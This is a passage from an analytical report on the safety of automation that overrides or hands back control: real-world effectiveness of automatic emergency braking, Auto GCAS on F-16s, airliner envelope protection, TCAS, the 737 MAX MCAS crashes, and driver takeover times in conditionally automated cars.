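The largest body of evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) used equipment records from nine carmakers for 98 million vehicles. Analysts at MITRE, the non-profit that runs the partnership, matched these records to police reports from 16 states and identified 7.7 million vehicles that had been in crashes.

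The researchers counted two kinds of crash: running into the vehicle ahead, which AEB should prevent, and being hit from behind, which AEB should hardly affect. The number of crashes of the second kind is therefore a rough measure of how much time a car spends in traffic. The researchers needed this measure, called quasi-induced exposure, because people with newer, better-equipped cars may drive more or less than others, which would distort a simple comparison of crashes per car.

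Vehicles with automatic emergency braking (AEB) hit the vehicle ahead 115,248 times and were hit from behind 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. For vehicles without AEB, the counts were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.76. The first ratio is 58% lower than the second, but factors other than AEB account for some of that difference. After adjusting for the driver's age and sex, alcohol, weather, light, speed limit, the type and age of the vehicle, and other factors, the analysts estimated a reduction of 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%.

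The reduction grew from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. It was smaller in the dark, in bad weather, on bends and for older drivers. It was also smaller for heavy vehicles and when something other than an ordinary passenger vehicle, such as a motorcycle or a bus, blocked the car's path.

In November 2025 the partnership broke the same data down by injury. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) puts the reduction at 55% for crashes with a moderate injury or worse, but 42% for crashes with a fatal or serious one. The analysts suggest that the worst crashes more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB isn't designed to deal with. The injury reductions include both crashes that AEB prevented and crashes that it made less severe, because a serious crash also drops out of the count if AEB slows the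 car enough to make it a minor one.

Researchers at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) applied a similar method to about 12 million General Motors vehicles from model years 2020–2024 and more than 700,000 police-reported crashes. They estimated that automatic emergency braking cut rear-end injury crashes by 57% (UMTRI, 2026). General Motors supplied the equipment records and is a partner in the research, but the institute made the estimates independently.

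Europa Press, a Spanish news agency, describes an August 2026 publication that covers about 495,000 rear-end crashes and also reports 49%. It uses equipment records for 98 million cars from nine manufacturers, so it is almost certainly based on the PARTS data again and adds less evidence than a separate study would.

AEB seems to reduce crashes in general by less than half. The insurers' data institute, a sister body of IIHS, found that the most basic package on Mazda cars, AEB with a collision warning, reduced claims for damage to other people's property by 13% (Mazda, 2026). These claims also cover parking knocks, side impacts and other crashes that front braking cannot prevent.

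### How far the comparison shows cause

Buyers who chose AEB may have been more careful drivers, and the police reports contain only rough stand-ins for carefulness, such as age and sex. Almost every car from recent model years has AEB, which leaves few without it for comparison. For vehicles from 2020 onwards, the analysts therefore had to assume that the general safety trend of earlier model years had continued. They also knew only whether a car had left the factory with AEB, not whether it was switched on. If some drivers had turned it off, the benefit of using it would be larger than 49%.

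Two checks make it unlikely that careful buyers explain most of the result. First, models that failed the government's braking tests showed a smaller reduction in real crashes than AEB-equipped vehicles in general, as one would expect if the braking itself was responsible. Second, MITRE (2025) replaced the control crashes with the mileage of individual vehicles, collected by telemetry and at dealer visits. This method gave a reduction of 50%, compared with 48% for the crash-based method, according to *PARTS*, NHTSA's page on the partnership. The mileage check shows that the choice of control crashes didn't produce the effect, though it doesn't remove differences between drivers.

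### Warning the driver, or braking as well

An earlier PARTS study, on model years 2015–2020, included enough cars that could only warn the driver. In that study, Aukema, Berman and colleagues, in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, estimated these reductions in rear-end crashes:

| Equipment | All rear-end crashes | Those with an injury |
|---|---|---|
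| Collision warning only | 16% (13–20%) | 19% (13–25%) |
| Warning and automatic braking | 49% (48–50%) | 53% (51–54%) |

In Inagaki and Sheridan's formulas, R is the probability that a driver responds properly to a warning, and it equals the benefit of the warning divided by the benefit of automatic braking. Here that would be 16/49, or about a third. The real R may be higher, because cars with only a warning may have had poorer sensors, and some drivers may have switched the warning off. But a designer who expected most drivers to respond in time would have been much too optimistic.

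This is good evidence for the first premise, that machines react faster than people. Both kinds of car detect the danger and warn the driver, and they differ mainly in whether they then act without the driver. Reaction time may not be the whole explanation, though. Europa Press also cites crash investigations by German insurers, in which 68% of cars with AEB had braked before impact, compared with 42% of cars without it. The cars with AEB had slowed by an average of 40 km/h before impact, and the others by 10 km/h. These figures need some caution, because the article doesn't give the number of crashes and passes on advice from a windscreen company that sells camera recalibration. If they are roughly right, more than half of the cars without AEB hit something before anyone had braked, which suggests that AEB also helps by detecting dangers that drivers miss.

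### Why pedestrians and lanes are harder

The results are weaker for other emergencies. Pedestrian AEB brakes for people on foot, and some versions also detect cyclists. Lane keeping assistance uses a camera to follow the lane markings, and briefly steers the car back when it drifts towards one. These are the estimated reductions in the crashes that each system is meant to prevent:

| System and type of crash | PARTS, all severities | PARTS, moderate injury or worse | UMTRI, injury crashes |
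|---|---|---|---|
| AEB, hitting the vehicle ahead | 49% | 55% | 57% |
| Pedestrian AEB, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 9% (injury crashes only) | 8% | 35% (pedestrians) |
| Lane keeping assistance, leaving the road | 5% | 9% | 14% |

The two sources report very different results for pedestrians. The General Motors vehicles were newer on average and came from one company, while PARTS pooled systems of very different quality, including some from 2015. PARTS also counted collisions with cyclists and people on scooters or in wheelchairs, whom many of those systems may have been unable to recognise. Its interval of 3% to 14% is based on only about 4,200 crashes of vehicles with the system. Pedestrians are also harder to detect in time than a slowing vehicle, since someone can step out from behind a parked van with less than a second to spare, often at night.

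PARTS found no reliable benefit from lane departure warnings alone. Adding lane centering, which steers continuously, gave a 4% benefit, no better than lane keeping's brief corrections. Lane keeping is limited because drivers can override the steering or switch the system off, and lane markings may be worn or missing. Auto Service World's *More drivers embrace lane departure prevention technology* reports an IIHS finding that fewer drivers now switch these systems off, so the benefit may grow.

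Some cars leave the road because they are already skidding, and a small steering correction can do little about that. In *Characterization of Lane Keeping and Departure Scenarios Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Driving Data*, Ali, Terranova and colleagues (2026) found that the driver had lost control before 22% of road-departure crashes and 69% of lane-departure crashes. The comparison is also less reliable for steering than for braking. Cars tend to leave the road on fast rural roads, whereas rear-end collisions happen mostly elsewhere, so being hit from behind is a poor measure of how often a car is at risk of leaving the road.

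Lane keeping assistance may still matter most in the worst crashes. NHTSA studied fatal crashes from 2016 to 2022 and estimated that vehicle models with the feature were 24% less likely to be in a fatal road departure. The interval around that estimate runs from 2% to 42%, so the true effect could be anything from trivial to very large.

### Braking for nothing

There are few good figures on how often AEB brakes when there is no danger, and most of the public evidence is complaints. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a magazine for truck drivers, the agency has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of automatic braking with nothing in the way. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. Other truckers told regulators that an overpass's shadow or a guardrail on a curve had set off the brakes. Eighteen complaints give little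 indication of the rate, and heavy trucks differ from cars, but a stationary truck on a motorway is very dangerous.

The PARTS figures allow an indirect check on whether false braking by cars often causes rear-end collisions. If it did, vehicles with AEB would be hit from behind more often per mile. The crash-based method divides by those collisions, so it would exaggerate the benefit and give a larger reduction than the mileage method.

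Judging by the crash counts for vehicles without AEB, false braking would have to increase hits from behind by nearly 40% to cancel out AEB's benefit. With an increase that large, the crash-based estimate would have been about 64% when the mileage-based one was 50%. The actual crash-based estimate was 48%. This rough calculation can't rule out a small number of such crashes or show how severe they are, but false braking anywhere near common enough to cancel out the benefit would be hard to miss.

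### Situations the designers did not prepare for

In November 2026 the American motoring organisation AAA published tests of AEB at intersections. CollisionWeek reports that AAA made 74 runs on a closed course with four 2026 models. All four avoided every collision in a standardised test in which the car turned left. When another vehicle turned into the car's path, the Tesla Model Y avoided hitting it, but the Chevrolet Equinox, Ford Explorer and Hyundai Tucson did not. The Tucson also failed to respond in left-turn runs when the turn signal was off.

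Human drivers are used to vehicles turning across their path. Whether these machines can handle a situation seems to depend mainly on whether their designers prepared them for it, however common it is. That fits the second premise, that people cope better with situations nobody planned for, but does not establish it, because a driver with the same second or two might also have crashed.

The PARTS and Michigan studies can't settle this either. They compare drivers who have AEB with drivers who don't, so they can't show how a machine handles surprises alone. They also look mainly at crashes into the back of another vehicle, which are among the most familiar kinds. Because they don't sort crashes by how unusual they were, they can't show whether drivers usually make strange situations better or worse.

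Automatic emergency braking avoids the hardest part of shifting control, which is getting a person ready to take over. The driver has normally been driving all along and regains control within seconds, often with the car stopped. The success of emergency braking is therefore weak evidence for the safety of systems that drive for half an hour and then require a person to take over.

### The stricter American standard

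In May 2024 NHTSA issued a rule that would make AEB compulsory on new cars and light trucks from September 2029 and set requirements that most current systems can't meet. According to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), cars would have to intervene at up to 90 mph for vehicles ahead and up to 45 mph for pedestrians.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers to September 2031. The change is not final, and the proposal allows 60 days for public comment. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that, in preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The head of the agency said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". NHTSA also asked for data on false braking and the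 dangers of unexpected braking, which suggests that the regulator doesn't have good figures either.

High speed makes both problems worse. At 90 mph, a car that has to act almost three seconds before impact must recognise an obstacle more than 100 metres away, and it has less time to confirm that the danger is real. Requiring cars to prevent more crashes at this speed may therefore lead to more false braking unless the sensors improve.

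Nearly all new cars already have AEB and would keep it, but the delay would postpone the gains that better systems could bring, particularly for pedestrians at night. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and found it especially confusing because the same government department was speeding up the introduction of driverless vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

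## Aircraft that override or protect the pilot

Some fighter jets have a counterpart to automatic emergency braking. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, flies it clear, and returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) worked on it for about three decades before it entered service on the F-16 in 2014. Airliners mostly have systems with less authority, which limit what pilots can do or tell them how to avoid another aircraft. MCAS, an airliner system with a lot of authority on the Boeing 737 MAX, acted on false readings and led to two crashes that killed 346 people.

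### A recovery at the last moment

Fighter pilots quite often crash working aircraft. A hard turn can drain enough blood from a pilot's brain to make the pilot pass out. The inner ear can give a false sense of which way is up, and a pilot searching for an opponent may not notice a dive. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind.

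Warnings had not solved the problem. As Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. In these cases R, the chance of a proper response to a warning, is close to zero.

The aircraft's computer stores a map of terrain heights. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment, and compares this path with the terrain plus a safety margin. According to Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, when the path touches that margin, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It stops pulling up once the aircraft will clear the ground.

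Height alone is a poor guide to danger, because an aircraft may be well above the ground when it is already too late to save it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, instead define safety by what a recovery would achieve. Let c(t) be the clearance above the terrain, after subtracting the safety margin, t seconds into a recovery that starts now. The pilot keeps control as long as

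smallest value of c(t) during the recovery > 0

and the computer takes over when that value reaches zero.

A simplified calculation shows how much height a recovery needs. In a dive at speed v and angle γ below the horizontal, a pull of n g turns the flight path upwards at a rate of g(n − cos γ)/v, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the speed stays constant, the aircraft levels out after losing a height of

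(v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

An aircraft in a 45-degree dive at 250 metres per second (about 490 knots) loses about 450 metres of height during a 5 g pull-up. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it loses about another 180 metres. Recovery must therefore start by about 630 metres, three and a half seconds before the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground.

The designers wanted the computer to wait almost that long. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Engineers concluded from the results that a recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have acted. In the dive above, 1.5 seconds corresponds to about 265 metres of height. The arbiter therefore doesn't need to measure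 whether the pilot is conscious or paying attention, because not having pulled up by then indicates that something is wrong.

### Why preventing collisions comes last

The designers ranked their requirements, which Shapiro lists in *Point of Recovery* as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. The ranking puts the system's purpose last and determines which requirement takes priority when they conflict.

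Under the first rule, Auto GCAS must not act if a subsystem it depends on has failed, even though the pilot then has no protection. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a faulty navigation unit, which could cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system also stays inactive during aerial refuelling and when the aircraft is flying too slowly. Under the second rule, it stays inactive during landings, and pilots can choose a smaller safety margin for low flying or switch it off.

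Pilots can also stop a recovery at any time, according to DefenceTalk's *Partnership refines, integrates life-saving auto collision avoidance technology* (2012). Test pilots could always override an earlier version too, but NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that even a slight input in the wrong direction could send the aircraft below its minimum altitude. The testers then reconsidered whether pilots should always be able to override the system.

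Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it lacked false alarms, but also because its recovery was a manoeuvre they already knew. One pilot in related research thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would lead pilots to switch the system off, so following the second rule also helps to prevent collisions. Pilots had been very resistant before the system entered service, but NASA's Mark Skoog, quoted in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, said that their opinion reversed completely within weeks. This is a developer's impression.

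The system may tempt pilots to take more risks. Two arrow-shaped marks on the pilot's display move toward each other as a recovery approaches, and Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots could use them to fly closer to the ground. AFRL reports that a test director for the F-35, a newer fighter, likewise warned pilots not to treat the system as a crutch.

### How many pilots it has saved

On 5 May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at more than 8 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, called on him three times to recover. Around the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up, and it levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

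The recovery began higher than usual. According to Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, the software's calculations assumed that the engine would stay at full power and the pilot would stay unconscious. But he woke up during the recovery and pulled back on the stick himself. He might conceivably have survived without help, but he had only seconds left and was briefly confused when he woke.

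A similar incident in Taiwan ended without a crash even though the aircraft lacked Auto GCAS. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that an F-16 pilot passed out in December 2025 and the aircraft fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000, but the pilot woke in time after repeated calls from another pilot. So some of the aircraft officially counted as saved by Auto GCAS might have narrowly avoided a crash without it.

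Automatic ground collision avoidance has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to figures Lockheed Martin gave on 2 December 2026 (JNS, *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*). The Air Force's lower figures seem to be older. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft when the most recent save was from July 2020, and its undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Hobbs and Li (2023), writing from within the laboratory, had given the same figures as Lockheed Martin by November 2023 in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*. The pilots outnumber the aircraft by one because one jet had two people on board, according to Asia Times.

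Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves of another fighter, the F-22, while Lockheed Martin counts one. In one of the disputed cases, the system only sounded an alert and the pilot pulled up. Adding the F-22s to the 12 F-16s gives 13 aircraft by Lockheed Martin's count or 15 by the Safety Center's.

Before Auto GCAS entered service, the Air Force forecast that it would save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the rest of the F-16's life. It has already prevented 12 crashes and is credited with saving 13 pilots. That total includes pilots who might have ejected, which the forecast seems to have allowed for. DefenceTalk reports 24 deaths in 34 crashes of this kind between 1992 and 2004, or about 0.7 deaths per crash, which is also the ratio in the forecast. At that rate, the 12 prevented crashes would have killed eight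 or nine people.

Counting saves is weaker evidence than comparing cars with and without AEB, because it leaves out any crashes the system caused or failed to prevent. Kevin Price of AFRL, a retired F-16 pilot, says the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the Air Force's main F-16 models. He works for one of the developers, but many ground collisions would be hard to overlook.

Israel has ordered the system for its F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will fit it to two of its jets. An airliner could not copy the fighter's manoeuvre, because its structure is designed for far less than a 5 g pull. At 2 g, pulling out of the same dive would take about 1,640 metres instead of 450. The computer would therefore have to take over much earlier, when an alert pilot might still be about to act.

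### Limits that pilots can or cannot exceed

In the Airbus A320, an airliner that entered service in 1988, the pilot's sidestick sends commands to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers keep the aircraft within set limits however far the pilot moves the stick, a feature called flight envelope protection. The aircraft can't bank more than 67 degrees, for example, or pull more than 2.5 g. The computers also limit the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

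Boeing traditionally gave the pilot final authority. Its 777 also has computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, but near a limit they only make the controls harder to move, and the pilot can exceed the limit by pushing or pulling harder. In Inagaki's terms for cars, Boeing chose soft protection rather than the hard protection Airbus uses.

A hard limit lets a pilot ask for maximum performance without having to judge where the danger begins. When an A320 lost power in both engines and landed on the Hudson River in 2009, US investigators found that the protections had allowed the captain to pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. Defenders of Boeing's approach can point to a China Airlines 747 that fell more than 30,000 feet in 1985. Its crew pulled about 5 g to recover, which damaged the aircraft, but everyone survived. A 2.5 g limit might have prevented that recovery,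 although envelope protection might also have prevented the fall. Modern Airbus and Boeing airliners have very low accident rates and differ in many other ways, so it is hard to tell from accident records which approach is safer.

Hard protection depends on accurate data. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in similar positions after take-off from Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stabilised it. They later disabled the protection by switching off some of the units supplying the data. In 2008, false data from one of three units made a Qantas A330 pitch down twice, injuring more than 100 people. After some failures, the computers automatically turn off most of the protections, which makes it even harder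 for pilots to take over from the failed automation.

### When a controller and a computer disagree

Most large airliners also have the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and estimates when they will be closest. It first alerts the crew to the traffic. If the danger remains, it issues an instruction to climb or descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. The two aircraft's systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The pilots normally fly the manoeuvre themselves, so TCAS depends on R in a way that Auto GCAS does not.

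On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev carrying mostly children and a DHL cargo Boeing were at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was working two stations, and maintenance had left him without his usual collision warnings and telephone lines. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept descending, as the controller had told them to, while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and also descended. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

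Either TCAS or the controller alone could have kept the aircraft apart. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. Without TCAS, the Boeing would probably have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below. The danger arose because the two crews obeyed different authorities. German investigators found that the international rules and the manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory about which instruction should prevail. Two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided the year before, when one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS.

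International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise. Engineers also changed the software so it can reverse its instructions in more cases where one crew is doing the opposite of what TCAS requires.

Even with a clear rule, a startled pilot may react late or too violently. TCAS is designed on the assumption that pilots will normally respond fairly gently and within five seconds. In 2009 Airbus obtained approval for a system that sends TCAS instructions to the autopilot, starting with the A380. If the autopilot is on, it flies the manoeuvre, so avoiding the collision no longer depends on the pilots' reaction time. The pilots keep authority because they can still disconnect the autopilot.

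### Landing without the pilot

Auto GCAS returns control within seconds, which helps only if the pilot can fly again, so emergency automatic landing systems cover cases where no one aboard can fly. Garmin's Autoland, which US regulators first approved in 2020 for a small single-engine aircraft, starts when a passenger presses a button or when it detects signs that the pilot may be incapacitated. It chooses an airport based on the runway, weather, terrain and fuel, broadcasts the planned landing by radio, then lands the aircraft, brakes, and shuts down the engine. A pilot who recovers can take back control by disconnecting it.

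Its first complete use in a real emergency came in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system engaged automatically and broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated, although both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious. They chose to leave it in control, and it landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

The arbiter was wrong about the pilots, but the error did no harm because the machine could do the whole task and the pilots could have stopped it. Although one landing is weak evidence of reliability, it suggests that giving control to a machine by mistake need not be dangerous.

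### MCAS and the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward. At a high angle of attack, the engines produced extra lift ahead of the wing, which made the control column feel too light to meet the certification rules. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

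In Boeing's first design, MCAS acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds, removed the g-force condition, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The revised MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. If the pilots moved the stabiliser back with the switches on their control columns, MCAS could act again five seconds after they released the switches. Each activation could last nearly ten seconds, so a few activations that the pilots did not fully correct could push the nose down harder than they could hold it up. Pulling back on the column, which stopped automatic nose-down movements on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS.

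On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave readings about 21 degrees too high after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain countered it each time until he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, a different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft. Helped by a third pilot in the cockpit, they switched off electric power to the stabiliser and flew on to their destination.

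Boeing had left MCAS out of these pilots' manuals, with the US regulator's agreement. It expected crews to treat any false activation as a known kind of stabiliser fault and to respond within about four seconds. US investigators later found that Boeing's tests of this assumption had not reproduced the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. The pilots had to diagnose the problem while the control column shook to warn of a stall and their instruments showed conflicting speeds and heights.

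After the first crash, Boeing told airlines about the danger and how to switch off the stabiliser's electric power. On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and the crew switched off the power. They then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel. But the engines were still at take-off power, and the plane was flying so fast that they apparently could not turn the wheel against the force of the air on the tail. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

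### Which differences mattered

Boeing's redesign, which US regulators approved in November 2020, changed almost every feature in which MCAS had differed from Auto GCAS:

| | Auto GCAS on the F-16 | MCAS before the crashes | MCAS since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against bad data | Stays inactive if a supporting system has failed | None; used one sensor | Compares two sensors and switches off if they disagree |
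| When it acts | Just before a predicted ground impact | When one sensor shows a high angle of attack | When both sensors show a high angle of attack |
| Repetition | Stops once the aircraft will clear the ground | Could act again after each correction | Acts once per event |
| Override | Pilot can interrupt it | Switches stop it, but the stabiliser stays where it is | Pilots can always overcome it with the column |
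| What pilots know | Training and a cockpit display | Not in the manual | Simulator training |

Both accidents could begin because nothing checked the sensor. The second sensor was working each time, so simply comparing the two would have revealed the fault. But the Lufthansa incident shows that adding sensors isn't enough if several can fail in the same way. That crew survived partly because they had height to spare and found a way to disable the protection.

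MCAS's repeated activation was probably the main reason a sensor fault led to a crash. The Lion Air captain countered individual activations more than 20 times, and if MCAS had acted only once, both crews would very likely have regained control. Switching MCAS off also left the stabiliser in the dangerous position MCAS had moved it to. When a pilot interrupts an Auto GCAS recovery, no comparable force remains on the controls.

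Pilots' knowledge seems to have mattered less, at least by itself. The crew that saved the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed had never been told about MCAS, and the Ethiopian crew had Boeing's instructions but still crashed. Better information might have prevented the Lion Air crash, but it could not make the hand wheel easier to turn.

The two systems also differed in how much their benefits could offset their mistakes. When Auto GCAS activates correctly, it prevents an almost certain crash into the ground. MCAS mainly made the controls feel right in a part of the flight envelope that airline pilots rarely enter, so even a very low rate of false activation could do more harm than good. Boeing in effect gave a minor handling aid the authority of an emergency system without the checks that such authority requires.

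## Handing control back to a driver

Unlike automatic emergency braking, a system that has steered the car for half an hour may hand control to a driver who is busy with an email. In conditional automation (Level 3), the car announces the transfer with a takeover request. In partial automation (Level 2), the supervising driver may get no request because the car has not detected a problem. Most experiments have studied announced takeovers, which are easier to time.

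### From the signal to steady steering

After a takeover request, a driver has to notice the signal, look up, grasp the wheel, understand the traffic, decide what to do, do it, and settle back into steady driving. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed several of these stages in a simulator with 60 people aged 20 to 76. The car drove itself along a motorway at 120 km/h while some drivers played Tetris on a tablet, a game the experimenters chose because it is hard to put down. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues measured how long the steering of 37 drivers in another simulator took to settle after they took back control at about 70 mph.

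| Stage | Time after the request or the switch to manual driving |
|---|---|
| Looks at the road | 3–4 s (90% of highly distracted drivers) |
| Has hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s (90%) |
| Has switched the automation off | 7–8 s (90%) |
| Has looked at a mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s (90%) |
| Steers steadily again | about 35–40 s (drivers as a group) |

Many drivers evidently switched the automation off before checking what was around them. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 170 metres in five seconds, a long way to drive without knowing whether the next lane is free. Drivers who had been driving manually throughout also needed time to check their mirrors after a warning, but the distracted drivers took up to five seconds longer.

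How quickly and how well drivers take back control depend on somewhat different things. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found in a simulator experiment that drivers who were more aware of the situation responded sooner, but spare mental capacity mattered more for how well they then drove.

### Why the average driver is the wrong one to design for

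In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the request, or from the appearance of the hazard, until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button. This does not include the time the driver needs to finish avoiding the hazard. They collected 520 average takeover times, each for one group of people in one set of conditions. These had a mean of 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

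The longest average takeover time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and they used much of it. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which reuses the data, treats this average as an outlier because no other exceeded 8.7 seconds. But drivers generally take longer when they have more time, as this experiment illustrates. Takeover time partly measures how quickly drivers think they need to act, so a very short time may simply mean that the situation was frightening.

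Comparisons within the same experiments show how much the conditions matter:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone, tablet or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Doing a visual task with free hands | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual request* | −1.41 s |

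*Five or fewer studies.

The effect of practice makes these results harder to apply to the road. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, whereas a real driver may not have had a takeover request for months. Nearly all the experiments also took place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt.

The time budget is the time between the request and the moment when the car reaches the limit of what it can handle. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and proposed setting it as

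time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

In a comparison of ten experiments, drivers needed an average of 2.65 seconds to take over, but the time budgets that the experimenters recommended left another 6 seconds for the driver to understand the scene and manoeuvre. Individual recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. A longer budget isn't always better, since a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

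The time allowed for a takeover has to cover slow drivers as well as average ones. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, young drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.61 seconds to take back control, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side. If these times followed a lognormal distribution, which has such a tail, about 5% of the drivers would need more than 7 seconds and 0.8% would need more than 10. A symmetrical bell curve with the same average and spread would put only 0.02% beyond 10 seconds, so a designer who wrongly assumed that shape would underestimate the number of drivers who need more than 10 seconds by a factor of more than 40.

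Without time pressure, some drivers can take a very long time to resume control. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in non-urgent conditions and found that their responses were slower and more variable when they had been reading a newspaper. The times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

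Zhang and colleagues point out that published average takeover times leave out people who never respond, because these drivers have no takeover time to include. *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, by the German inspection company DEKRA, describes a test in which drivers had their hands on the wheel after 5.1 seconds on average, but four people did not try to take over. It does not treat those four as a minor exception, and they matter more than the average if a car needs its driver.

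### Level 3 on the road

The main international rules for Level 3 cars are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which came into force in January 2021. It allows a car to drive itself only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, which in practice restricted self-driving to traffic jams. An amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h from January 2023.

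When the car approaches a limit, it issues what the regulation calls a transition demand and shuts off any film or game on its built-in screens. The driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins a fallback stop. It then brakes fairly gently with its hazard lights on and comes to rest in its lane or, if it can change lanes, somewhere safer such as the hard shoulder. The car must also check that the driver is available. This matters because drivers in *Asleep at the automated wheel*, a simulator experiment, showed signs of fatigue after 15 to 35 minutes of automated driving, and several closed their eyes for extended periods.

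A ten-second warning would be long enough for most of the first responses in the experiments, though not for every driver to check the mirrors. But the car can give that much warning only if it detects the problem ten seconds ahead, which at 130 km/h is 361 metres. Suppose its sensors can recognise a fallen load at 150 metres, about four seconds away. That is too late for a ten-second warning, but the car can still stop in time, since stopping takes about 92 metres with the braking and delay assumed earlier for AEB.

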